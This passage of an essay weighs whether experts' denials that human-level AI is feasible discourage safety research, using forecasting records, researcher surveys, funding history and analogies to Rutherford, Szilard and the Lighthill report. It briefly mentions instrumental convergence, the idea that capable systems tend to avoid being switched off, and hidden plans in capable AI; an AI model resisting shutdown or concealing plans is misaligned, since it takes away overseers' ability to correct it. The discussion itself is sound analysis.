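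Todd chose which forecasts to include, and the results suited him because he had argued publicly that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. Many of the forecasts were about mathematics and programming benchmarks, which companies can train for and computers can grade. Most of the cautious forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

### Forecasts that were too fast

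Self-driving cars are the usual counterexample. In 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. At the end of 2024, driverless cars provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to the estimate LEAP gave its panelists. Mayland assumed this share would double every year, reaching 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. The median expert expected 7.3% in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Mayland as saying he suspects the experts gave too little weight to regulation and to the work of expanding city by city.

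In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton advised hospitals to stop training radiologists because he expected AI to read scans better than they did within five years. Hospitals still employ plenty of radiologists, and Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong*, reports that Hinton has conceded the point. Bolt concludes that AI raises productivity without eliminating jobs, but one occupation is limited evidence for such a broad claim.

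These overoptimistic forecasts give people good reason to distrust confident dates, but they mostly concern machines that have to work in the physical world or the replacement of a whole job, where somebody has to take responsibility for mistakes. The forecasts that underestimated progress mostly concern tasks done entirely on a computer. Hinton's prediction mixed the two by treating scan reading as the whole job, when it is only one of a radiologist's tasks.

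Experts have not always underestimated AI, so their record doesn't justify moving every forecast earlier. A forecaster whose predictions about mathematics were far too late may be about right on when AI could do a nurse's job. Most researchers' definitions of human-level AI require only desk work, but a definition that required whole occupations would add many of the obstacles that delayed robotaxis.

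### What a good record says about "never"

We will know by 2040 whether a forecast of human-level AI by that year was right, but a forecast that it will never arrive can only be proved wrong, because it could always arrive later.

Scoring rules can favor forecasters who think human-level AI is impossible. Suppose Piet thinks machines can never be intelligent, and each December he gives a 0% probability that human-level AI will arrive in the coming year. His colleague Rosa always gives 3%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, Piet scores 0 and Rosa scores 0.0009 in each year it doesn't arrive. In the year it does, Piet scores 1 and Rosa scores 0.9409. If at least 66 years without it come first, Piet's total is still better than Rosa's, even though he ruled out something that happened.

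The Brier score hardly distinguishes between forecasts of 0% and 3%, though that may be the most important difference for safety research. A logarithmic score, another common rule, would give Piet an infinite penalty if an event he had assigned zero probability happened. Until then, his record would be flawless.

In the persuasion tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with the risks they assigned to the rest of the century, including the risk from AI. That may change as more questions get answers, but so far a good short-term record gives little reason to trust anyone's views about 2100, and even less to trust a claim that human-level AI will never be built.

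A better test is to look at the reasons experts give. Armstrong and Sotala recommend extracting a checkable prediction from any philosophical claim, even if the prediction is weaker than the claim. For instance, they turn the Gödel argument against AI into the prediction that programmers of advanced systems will have trouble with self-reference. If Piet says that machines will never be intelligent because they can only recombine what people have written, he should expect them to fail at problems that nobody has solved. When they succeed, he loses that reason and should be less sure of his conclusion, though he may have other reasons and the conclusion could still be true.

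When a predicted date passes without human-level AI, that is only weak evidence that it will never arrive. Simon's timetable was wrong because no machine could do all human work by 1985, but someone who expected such machines in 2050 would also have predicted that there would be none by 1985. A denial can also look sound until shortly before it is proved wrong, as Ernest Rutherford's dismissal of atomic energy did.

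One of the tournament's unresolved questions is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the specialists 9%. If he does, both groups will score badly, and anyone who said "never" will have to dispute his definition of AGI to defend that answer. Otherwise, Piet, who gave it 0%, will score best, and the superforecasters will score slightly better than the specialists.

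## The argument that denying feasibility undercuts safety research

A claim that human-level AI will never arrive can look sound for decades, as Piet's good scores illustrate. If such claims also stop people from preparing, a mistaken one could do a lot of damage before anybody found out. Stuart Russell clearly worries about this, but he didn't spell out every step between a report that calls superhuman machines impossible and a shortage of safety research. One can reconstruct the argument from his writing and that of others who share his worry:

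1. What a field says is possible influences which problems its members, students and funders take seriously.
2. Few people will study how to control a machine that they think can't exist.
3. The research takes many years, so it can't wait until somebody has shown that the machine is possible.
4. The field may be wrong.

If all four are true, a field that calls human-level AI impossible may have no good way to control it when it arrives. "Safety research" here means work on keeping control of very capable systems, because other safety work, such as testing a self-driving car's brakes, doesn't require believing that human-level AI is possible.

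The reconstruction goes beyond what Russell said. He accused the Stanford panel of dismissing a risk without evidence, but he didn't say that anyone had dropped a project because of the panel's report.

### How a field's opinion could discourage people

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than twenty years, offers a psychological explanation of the first step. His *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) describes a 1968 experiment in which groups of three students filled in a questionnaire while smoke poured into the room. In five of the eight groups, nobody reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. In later versions, students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time.

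Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers are in a similar position. They are afraid of looking foolish, so they glance at their colleagues, who are also trying to look calm. A fire alarm solves this problem because everybody hears it at once and nobody is embarrassed to leave. He expects no equivalent for AGI, since people will always be able to argue that the latest advance was easier than it looked. If he's right, an official report that calls superhuman machines probably impossible is worse than silence, because it reassures people that they can ignore the warning signs.

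Yudkowsky also describes a conference panel of famous researchers who mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two panelists gave tentative answers, one of which was a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking them. He concluded that the panel had been saying what sounded respectable rather than forecasting. This is one anecdote from someone with a strong view, and the panelists may simply have been careful people who disliked being put on the spot. But it's odd for someone who is unsure what AI will be able to do in two years to be sure about the next few decades.

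The smoke experiment is an imperfect comparison. The students had a few minutes to react and only two strangers to look to for cues, whereas AI researchers have had years, and those who worry about superintelligence can easily find well-known colleagues who agree with them.

Career concerns may deter researchers more than embarrassment does. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) gives the example of a young researcher who avoids an important topic because the community doesn't seem to value it and reviewers would probably reject the paper. Suppose a doctoral student wants to study how people could control machines more capable than themselves. The student's supervisor may be open-minded about AGI and still advise choosing a topic that reviewers will respect. The student could then drop the topic even if neither of them believes that AGI is impossible.

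Funders can also respond to official assessments. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh report on AI for Britain's Science Research Council, which then severely cut its support for the field. This is fairly good evidence for the argument's first step, although Lighthill was judging the field's progress and not the risks AI would pose if it succeeded.

Companies can also use doubt to avoid regulation. In the 1950s tobacco companies began to promote doubt about the link between smoking and cancer for this reason, and other industries later copied them. An AI company could do the same by quoting honest academics who doubt that AGI is possible. However, companies that tell investors AGI is close can hardly tell regulators that it's impossible, so they would do better to cast doubt on the risks.

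If official statements are so influential, though, a statement that AGI is feasible would also have effects, and some people think they would be bad. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want people to treat AI as a normal technology that spreads gradually, like electricity, and not as a potential superintelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that talk of AGI creates an illusion of agreement about the field's goals. On this view, a panel that declared AGI feasible would help companies raise money and draw attention away from people harmed by existing systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) made a related complaint that the most impressive examples of AI working alone usually turn out to have people in a central role, though the Navier–Stokes proof has made that claim much harder to defend.

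Some evidence supports the worry about hype. O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed 4,260 researchers in mid-2024 for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). Those who thought AGI was inevitable were much more likely than others to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Declaring AGI feasible might therefore recruit more people to build it than to control it.

*AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) replies that nobody has to choose between present harms and future risks, because work on building safe machines can help with both. This is partly right. A method that reveals why a neural network made a decision could expose bias in a bank's lending today and a hidden plan in a more capable system later. But if a project on biased lending and a project on superintelligence have nothing in common, a funder with one grant still has to choose between them.

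A better reply is that hype is a bad reason to deny something that may be true. A panel can say that it knows of no obstacle to human-level AI, doesn't know when anyone will build it, and sees no reason to hurry. Companies might quote only the first part, but the panel would still have given readers an accurate account.

### Safety research on existing systems

The objection to the second step is that people can do useful safety research without thinking about human-level AI. Existing models give confident wrong answers, and users can trick them into helping with crimes. Researchers can study these failures, and much of what they learn may apply to more capable systems.

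Specialists seem to favor practical work on evaluating and monitoring systems. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked 53 of them to rate 105 areas of technical research by importance and by likelihood of progress, and multiplied the two ratings. The practical work scored higher than theoretical work. A researcher who thinks AGI is impossible could still work on most of the practical topics.

Many sceptics also support a little research on the more distant problem. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2020), about Russell's *Human Compatible*, repeats a joke of Alexander's that Russell quotes in the book. In the joke, sceptics and believers both think that nobody should panic and that "a couple of bright people" should start work on the problem, and they differ only in which point they put first. The position of the 2009 AAAI panel fits this description quite well.

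Some problems barely arise until machines outperform the people in charge of them. Researchers call methods for checking and controlling such machines "scalable oversight." A competent programmer can read a short program written by a model and decide whether it is safe to run, but a person's approval doesn't mean much if the model writes a million lines that no programmer fully understands. This has partly happened already in mathematics, where OpenAI used a second model to check its Navier–Stokes proof.

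Researchers can imitate the problem with existing systems, for instance by having a weak model supervise a stronger one. But someone who thinks machines will never surpass their supervisors has little reason to spend years on that. So the second step seems to hold for less research than it first appears to, though this is the research Russell cares about most.

### Whether the work can wait

Andrew Ng, who has led AI research at Google and Baidu, compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". Russell replied that if astronomers found a large asteroid that was going to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start working on a way to deflect it, because nobody could say in advance how long that would take. He also thought Ng's comparison was misleading because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas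 companies are spending heavily on more capable AI. He preferred to compare AI research to a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe or eat there.

Yudkowsky credits Russell with another version, in which aliens are due to land in thirty years. Yudkowsky argues that someone who wants to start preparing later should be able to produce a schedule of what to do and when, and that without one they are just procrastinating. If AI researchers can think of nothing useful to do yet, he suggests that they spend two timed hours sincerely trying.

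The harm done by a late start depends on how long the work takes. Suppose that human-level AI will arrive in 2060, that learning to control it takes 20 years, and that researchers don't accept that it is coming until 2055. If they start then, they will finish in 2075, 15 years too late. A crash programme at twice the normal speed would take 10 years and still finish five years late. They would have to work four times as fast to finish by 2060, and extra funding can't speed up every part of the work that much. It takes about five years to train a doctoral student, and many experiments depend on the results of earlier ones.

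The economist Robin Hanson thinks such examples assume too much knowledge. Hanson's *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020) says that Russell's warning is less like being told about an asteroid than like being told about the possibility of nuclear weapons in the year 1500, when people could have done almost nothing useful about them. Hanson points out that nobody knows how future AI systems will be organised, and that they might be collections of many limited services rather than single agents with broad goals. Engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent its failures, and he sees no reason to do otherwise with AI. He would collect general resources and wait, since he expects people to know a lot more a decade before the problem arrives.

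This is a serious objection, and some arithmetic makes it look stronger. A fund that earns 5% a year above inflation grows about sevenfold in 40 years, so a million dollars saved in 2020 would buy about $7 million of research in 2060, done by people who know what the machines are like. To match that, research in 2020 would have had to be about seven times as useful per dollar as research in 2060.

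Hanson's plan needs a decade's warning, because savings can pay for more researchers but can't give them more time. The crash programme in the earlier example would finish just in time with ten years' notice, but not with five. Yudkowsky thinks even the leading scientists often get less than five years' warning, and he cites the early history of aviation and nuclear energy.

Early work can also be worthwhile without solving the whole problem. Suppose that 12 of the 20 years of work can be done without knowing what the machines will look like, but the other eight have to wait. If researchers have finished the first 12 years of work by 2055, a double-speed programme can finish the rest by 2059. If they have done nothing, it finishes in 2065. But if Hanson is right that hardly any of the work can be done early, the programme finishes late either way, and the money spent early is wasted.

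The record of early safety research is mixed so far. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, writes that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 was technical research on building smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe (MIRI 2025). It then switched to warning people about the race towards superintelligence. Hanson could reasonably point out that the people who started earliest changed their plans. But in 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind worked out how to train a system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better, partly to make AI safer. Companies later used this method to get chatbots to follow instructions. The work was certainly not wasted, though it also made the chatbots more useful, which probably sped up the race.

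### How small a chance is worth preparing for

The fourth step, that the field may be wrong, is true, but the argument needs the chance of error to be large enough to matter. Physicists may also be wrong that perpetual motion machines are impossible, yet hardly anyone thinks governments should fund research into the dangers of such machines.

There are general reasons to think the chance of human-level AI isn't tiny. Yudkowsky argues that progress depends on what the best-informed people know, so an average researcher's ignorance of how to build AGI is weak evidence about how far away it is. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) similarly argues that breakthroughs are inherently unpredictable. He quotes John McCarthy, who said in 1977 that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years. Russell thought this was still true in 2022.

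To see how large the chance must be, suppose that a government is considering spending $20 billion on research into controlling human-level AI. Its advisers assume that if somebody builds such AI without this research, there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion, a little less than the world economy produces in a year. They also assume that the research would reduce that chance to 9%. These numbers are invented. If human-level AI arrives, the research prevents an expected loss of

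0.01 × $100 trillion = $1 trillion.

If it never arrives, the research prevents nothing. So if p is the probability that it arrives, the research is worth its cost when

p × $1 trillion > $20 billion,

which means when p is more than 2%.

An adviser who thinks human-level AI is unlikely, with a 10% chance of ever existing, should still vote for the research, because she expects it to prevent $100 billion of harm. An adviser should vote against it only if she is more than 98% sure that human-level AI will never exist. Few respondents to Grace's 2023 survey were anywhere near that sure.

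The threshold depends on the other assumptions, however. If the research would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 10% to 9.9%, the threshold rises to 20%, and a reasonable sceptic could vote no. Hanson's objection therefore matters here too. If early work achieves little, even a fairly likely danger may not justify funding that work now.

The larger a programme is, the higher the probability needed to justify it. Hanson doesn't accept that Russell is asking for only a couple of bright people. Nearly all AI systems pursue fixed objectives that people give them, and Russell wants engineers to replace them with systems that are uncertain about what people want and keep learning about it. Hanson calls this a huge and expensive change to the whole field. If it cost $500 billion and prevented the same $1 trillion of expected harm, the threshold would be 50%. A programme on that scale might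 prevent much more harm, but a sceptic could still consistently support some safety research and reject Russell's larger proposal.

The calculation can also be pushed too far in the other direction. If the catastrophe is human extinction, many people would put the harm at far more than $100 trillion, and some would include the loss of all future generations. The threshold could then fall to one in a billion or lower. By the same reasoning, the government should fund defences against almost any disaster that somebody can describe, which suggests that the reasoning has gone wrong. But the case for safety research doesn't depend on such tiny probabilities, because it holds at 5% or 10%, which many people who call human-level AI "unlikely" would accept.

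### Whether doubters want less safety research

The first two steps are claims about how people behave, so surveys can partly test them. If doubting AGI makes people neglect safety, we would expect researchers who doubt AGI to care less about safety than other researchers do.

Researchers who are sceptical of artificial general intelligence (AGI) do seem to care less about its risks, but many still care. Michael and colleagues surveyed 327 active researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, in May and June 2022. Of those who took a side, 58% agreed that understanding AGI and its benefits and risks should be a significant priority for their field, and 57% agreed that recent work was a significant step towards AGI. Among researchers who wanted AGI to be a priority, 74% saw significant progress towards it, compared with 37% of the rest.

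Out of every 100 such researchers, 58 wanted AGI to be a priority, and about 15 of those 58 saw no significant progress towards it. About 26 of the other 42 also saw no significant progress. So about 15 of the 41 doubters, or a little over a third, still thought their field should give priority to AGI, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who saw progress. Interest in AGI is apparently much lower among doubters, but it doesn't disappear. The survey can't show how people who think AGI is impossible would answer, because these doubters only doubted that recent work was leading to it.

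Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked more directly about safety. His survey had 111 respondents, mostly academics, and a response rate of about 10%. He defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so at least 19% agreed with both. They may have been thinking of catastrophes that don't require AGI, such as an accident with an automated weapon. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

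Field also asked how well respondents knew ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew the ideas were generally more worried. For example, 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of those who weren't. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the research.

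That may be true, but causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The links were also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the opinion that people overstate catastrophic risks, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

Field randomly gave respondents one of four short texts to test whether reading it changed their opinions. One was by Russell, two were other warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI. None changed opinions significantly. But only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 per text, so he could have missed a small or moderate effect. Reading for a few minutes is also a poor test of how years of hearing colleagues' views affect opinions.

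The largest of these surveys suggests that thinking AGI is inevitable isn't enough to make it a researcher's main worry. O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers to name the one thing that most worried them about AI. Just over half of the sample agreed that AGI was inevitable, and 5% of that group named existential risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people want, compared with 1% of the other researchers. Hype was named by 2% of those who thought AGI was inevitable and 10% of the others. The difference in concern about existential risk and alignment is consistent with the second step of the argument, but the great majority of those who thought AGI was inevitable still named something else, such as misuse or misinformation.

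This question is a strict test, because people who fear extinction may fear misinformation slightly more. "Inevitable" is also a stronger word than "possible". Someone who thinks humanity could build AGI but might decide not to would have to disagree that AGI is inevitable, so the 24% who disagreed don't all think AGI is impossible.

### What researchers think their colleagues think

Yudkowsky's explanation holds only if researchers misjudge each other, as the coughing students did when each thought the other two were calm. Michael and colleagues could check this because they also asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree with each statement.

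Respondents guessed their colleagues' views on AGI fairly accurately, though they were badly wrong on some other subjects. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues thought scaling up existing techniques would solve practically any important problem in NLP, when only 17% did. Because respondents knew that opinion on AGI was split, by 2022 there was little hidden concern in NLP for a fire alarm to reveal.

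Yusuf might still be put off by an accurate impression. If three reviewers are drawn at random from researchers like these, there is about an 80% chance that at least one doesn't think AGI should be a priority, and a 38% chance that at least two don't. A fair reviewer can accept a good paper on a subject that seems unimportant, but many students wouldn't want to rely on that. This effect is weaker than the one claimed in the first step, and it would happen without any official report.

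### Opinions about safety and about dates

Grace asked respondents in successive surveys how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with how much it does now. For each survey, the table shows the share who answered "more" or "much more" and the date by which respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines that can do every task.

| Survey | Higher priority for safety research | Even odds for every task |
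|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 47% | 2061 |
| 2022 | About 70% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 70% | 2047 |

The two columns don't change together, as they should if researchers' views on safety followed their views on when human-level AI would arrive. Support for safety research rose by more than 20 percentage points while the predicted date hardly changed. The predicted date then moved 13 years earlier, and support stayed the same. Most of the rise in support probably came early, since *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) had already found 68% in favour. The Stanford report had come out before then and evidently didn't prevent the rise.

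*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that the surveys defined safety research differently, which could explain some of the rise. The definitions are also broad. The older one that Grace and colleagues used gives as examples both research on long-term existential risks and policy research on how to maximise AI's benefits to the public, so respondents may have wanted more of the second and none of the first. In the same survey, 55% said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research, so many of the 70% can't have been very alarmed.

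### Money and new centres since 2015

Whether anyone does safety research matters more than what researchers say in surveys. For a long time, very few people did it. MIRI was already working on it in 2000, when most AI researchers avoided the subject, so a field's disapproval doesn't stop everyone. But a few determined people outside universities are a poor substitute for a research field.

This began to change in 2015. That January, Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial, and in December he and others founded OpenAI, which promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) counted publications and found a significant increase in research activity from 2015 on. They judged that most of the technical problems were still open.

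The University of California, Berkeley, announced Russell's Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence in the last week of August 2016, with about $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy. The Stanford report he later criticised came out the same week. Cambridge opened its Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in October, with a grant of £10 million. These grants show that major funders were already willing to pay for such research while official panels were sceptical. They don't show how funders reacted to the remark about superhuman robots, because the money for both centres was in place before anyone had read it.

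Governments joined in later. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023, and several other countries followed. Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) include staff from the British, Korean and Japanese institutes and from the EU's AI Office. Ten years after the Stanford report, far more people and institutions work on safety than before it.

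This makes it hard to argue that the report did great damage, but it may still have done some. Suppose the number of safety researchers grew from 100 to 1,000 in a decade, but would have grown to 1,200 without the panel's remark. Observers would see 900 new researchers and couldn't tell that the remark had kept out another 200.

The panel's opinion may have mattered so little because the early money came from outside the AI field. Musk and Open Philanthropy didn't need the field's approval. Public research councils usually ask established researchers to judge proposals, so a field's scepticism should affect them more, as it did in Britain after Lighthill's report. If the argument's first step is true anywhere, it's probably true of ordinary academic grants, and the growth of centres with rich private donors can't test that.

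The growth in safety papers also has other explanations. DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best Go players in March 2016, and ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Each could have made people think that human-level AI was more feasible and that safety was more urgent, without either opinion causing the other. AI research as a whole also grew enormously, so some of the increase would have happened even if safety had stayed the same small share of the field.

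An experiment could separate these explanations better than another survey. Researchers could recruit several hundred new doctoral students in AI and show half of them the Stanford panel's sentence from 2016 and the other half the AAAI report's sentence from 2025 about "no intrinsic obstacles". Each student would then divide an imaginary grant between several projects, including one on controlling machines more capable than people. If both groups divided the money the same way, a single official sentence probably has little direct effect on students, although years of hearing similar opinions from supervisors and reviewers might still influence them.

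## Other technologies that experts ruled out

Nobody seems to have run that experiment, but history provides a rougher test. Experts in other fields have also ruled out technologies, and historians have studied how some of those experts reached their judgement and what happened to the research afterwards.

### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Stuart Russell gives an example from nuclear physics in *Human Compatible*. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that hopes of getting power from atoms were "moonshine". The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech the next day and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. As Russell tells it, the problem went from impossible to more or less solved within a day.

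Rutherford had good evidence. The year before, two physicists in his laboratory, John Cockcroft and E. T. S. Walton, had fired protons at lithium and split some of its nuclei. Each split released about 17 million electron volts (a unit for very small energies), far more than the proton carried, and newspapers promised an end to manual labour. But *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) reports that only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. At a million electron volts per proton, the protons would carry about six million times as much energy as the splits released.

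Newspapers printed the speech in several versions. In the one that Badash and colleagues quote, Rutherford dismissed anyone who thought people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In the London Times, he said that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a physics blog post that reprints the Times version, calls the remark perfectly reasonable for the machine he was discussing. Two days after the speech, the Evening Star in his native New Zealand reduced it to one sentence. Its article, *Marsh of Science* (1933), said that hopes of releasing the atom's energy had been "proved to be moonshine" by experiments. Rutherford's claim about current methods was true, but the article left out that limit and so implied that no method would work.

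Physicists didn't all agree with Rutherford about atomic energy. American reporters found three scientists who agreed with him and two who were less sure. Ernest Lawrence, one of the two, called releasing the energy "purely a matter of marksmanship". In 1934 the Russian theorist Lev Landau said that someone only had to find a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons. Niels Bohr was more pessimistic than Rutherford, and said in 1936 that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, "the remoter this goal seems to become".

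Some historians doubt that Rutherford meant what he said. John Jenkin argues, in a paper described by Backreaction, that Rutherford foresaw a terrible weapon and talked down the prospect to delay it. Some evidence supports this. Around 1930 Rutherford told Maurice Hankey, secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, that nuclear experiments might one day matter to the country's defence. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, he also feared that nuclear energy might come before people had learned to live in peace.

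If Jenkin is right, Rutherford's denial was an attempt to reduce a risk, so Russell can't use it as an example of complacency. But Rutherford told an old friend in private that he slept soundly, because if atoms could be set off like that, it would have happened long ago. And in a public lecture in January 1936, he said that the neutron "opens up new possibilities" for getting energy from nuclei, if someone could produce slow neutrons using little energy. He probably wouldn't have said this in public if he were trying to hide the danger. Badash and colleagues think he was probably just irritated by wild speculation, which seems more likely.

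### What Szilard had worked out

A neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element releases two neutrons whenever it absorbs one, those two lead to four, and so on in a chain reaction. After 80 doublings there are about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly one for every atom in half a kilogram of uranium.

Historians dispute when Szilard thought of this. *Nuclear Fission* says that he visited Rutherford's laboratory after the speech and proposed a chain reaction that used charged particles rather than neutrons. Rutherford, who knew how rarely such particles hit anything, was annoyed. Szilard later told his friend Edward Teller that he had been thrown out of the office, and the visit may have led him to consider neutrons. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* also presents the idea as developing more slowly, through exchanges between several disciplines.

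The Nuclear Weapon Archive says that the patent Szilard applied for in June 1934 made him the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb. The historian Alex Wellerstein went through the patent's equations on his blog, Restricted Data, and found that they don't describe an atomic bomb. In Szilard's main example, carbon absorbs a bound pair of neutrons and emits a single one, which beryllium absorbs before emitting another pair. Nobody had ever observed such pairs. Even if they existed, each step would produce only one particle for the next, so the reaction would never grow. Szilard also suggested that beryllium might release two free neutrons for each one that struck it, which would make the reaction grow, but that process uses up energy. He didn't know of any element that would work. In March 1934 he had written a claim that mentioned uranium and thorium, but he removed it from the final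 version.

Wellerstein concludes that it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard before 1939. His reading is more convincing than the Archive's because he checks whether the device would have worked.

Szilard took the danger seriously anyway. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. He predicted that people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), British physicists were unenthusiastic because they thought his chain reaction was unworkable, suspected that he wanted to make money from his patents, and hated the idea of secrecy in science. The War Office refused the patent that October, but the Admiralty agreed a few months later to keep it secret. MIRI later took an interest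 in Szilard's efforts as an early attempt to avert a predicted danger. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, conducted for MIRI's project in 2014, Grace asked how Szilard had expected a patent to help.

By the end of 1938 Szilard had given up too. In a memoir printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls spending two weeks on experiments with indium, his last promising element, and finding that neutrons didn't split it. He wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That December, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, whose atoms are little more than half as heavy, which meant the uranium nucleus had split in two. A month later Szilard cabled London to ask the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

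Solving the problem took more than five years, rather than a day, and required a discovery that Szilard didn't make. By then Szilard, the most determined believer in chain reactions, had stopped looking for one. The story is less dramatic than Russell's version but arguably more worrying, because even the person with the best reason to expect the breakthrough had no warning of it.

Badash and colleagues explain well why fission surprised so many physicists. Optimists hoped to improve known processes, sceptics showed that these were hopeless, and nobody expected a nucleus to break into large pieces. Enrico Fermi's group in Rome had been splitting uranium since 1934 without realising it. When Robert Oppenheimer heard the news of fission from Berlin, he produced a proof that it was impossible. A few hours later he saw the evidence on a colleague's screen, and he soon began discussing bombs.

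Rutherford's remark doesn't seem to have slowed research on nuclei. Physicists wanted to understand nuclei whether or not they could supply energy, and Hahn and Strassmann weren't looking for an energy source. Its effect on work on the dangers of nuclear energy is harder to judge, because Szilard was almost the only person who attempted any.

### The Lighthill report

The *Lighthill Report* on AI (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) looks like a more direct case, since the Science Research Council, which asked for it, was the main funder of research in British universities. Lighthill, an expert on fluids from outside AI, called his survey a "highly personal view" formed in two months of reading and talking to researchers. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found in the archives that he charged for 39 days' work.

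Lighthill divided AI into three kinds of work. Advanced automation (category A) was meant to replace people in particular tasks, such as reading printed text. Computer studies of the nervous system (category C) were meant to explain how brains work. He thought both had made respectable progress and belonged with neighbouring subjects such as engineering and psychology. Category B, which stood for both "bridge" and "building robots", was supposed to unite the other two into a science of intelligent machines, and he thought it had achieved very little. One of his reasons was the "combinatorial explosion" in the number of possibilities that a program has to search.

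In a passage quoted in the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he doubted "the whole concept of AI as an integrated field of research". He didn't say that human-level AI was impossible, but the practical effect was much the same for anyone who wanted to build a general intelligence, because their work was in category B.

In a debate with Lighthill at the Royal Institution, John McCarthy pointed out that physicists had studied turbulence for a hundred years without fully understanding it. According to McCarthy (1990), Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence too. Other experts on fluids kept working on it and made considerable progress. The BBC left the exchange out of its broadcast, which McCarthy regretted because viewers could have used it to judge how easily Lighthill gave up on a science.

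According to a website that reproduces it, the sceptical report caused a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among Britain's academic establishment that lasted almost a decade. The next major British programme grew out of a meeting in September 1982. The report may have set British AI back ten years.

Historians are more cautious. Agar shows that the council steered Lighthill before he began his report, which was supposed to be independent. Thomas Haigh goes further in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, writing that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI laboratory in the country. Other departments at Edinburgh also resented the publicity Michie's group received and its light teaching load, and Christopher Longuet-Higgins, another leading AI researcher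 there, took Lighthill's side.

None of these historians estimates how much the report contributed to the cut. We can say only that it made an unpopular laboratory easier to cut and probably lowered the field's reputation among people who had no opinion of their own. If the council had already half decided on the cut, the report reflected the council's wishes at least as much as it influenced the council's spending. That makes the Lighthill case weaker evidence that funders follow a field's stated views than the order of events suggests.

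Lighthill's report may have had almost no effect outside Britain. Haigh thinks it's unclear whether it caused any broad collapse. In 1973 Congress barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a military purpose, which would have hurt the big American AI laboratories even without the report. Membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 that year to 3,500 in mid-1978. Membership doesn't measure funding, and Haigh accepts that the few elite laboratories may have suffered, but growth that fast shows that the field wasn't dying.

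Lighthill, who had an interest in defending his report, claimed in 1982 that it had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. The same year, Roger Needham, who had agreed with most of Lighthill's report, co-wrote another one that recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

Britain had no research programme on the risks of AI to cut. The statistician I. J. Good, whom Lighthill consulted, had raised the subject in 1965 when he predicted an intelligence explosion, but hardly anyone had taken it up even before Lighthill's report.

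### Drexler, Smalley and the nanobots

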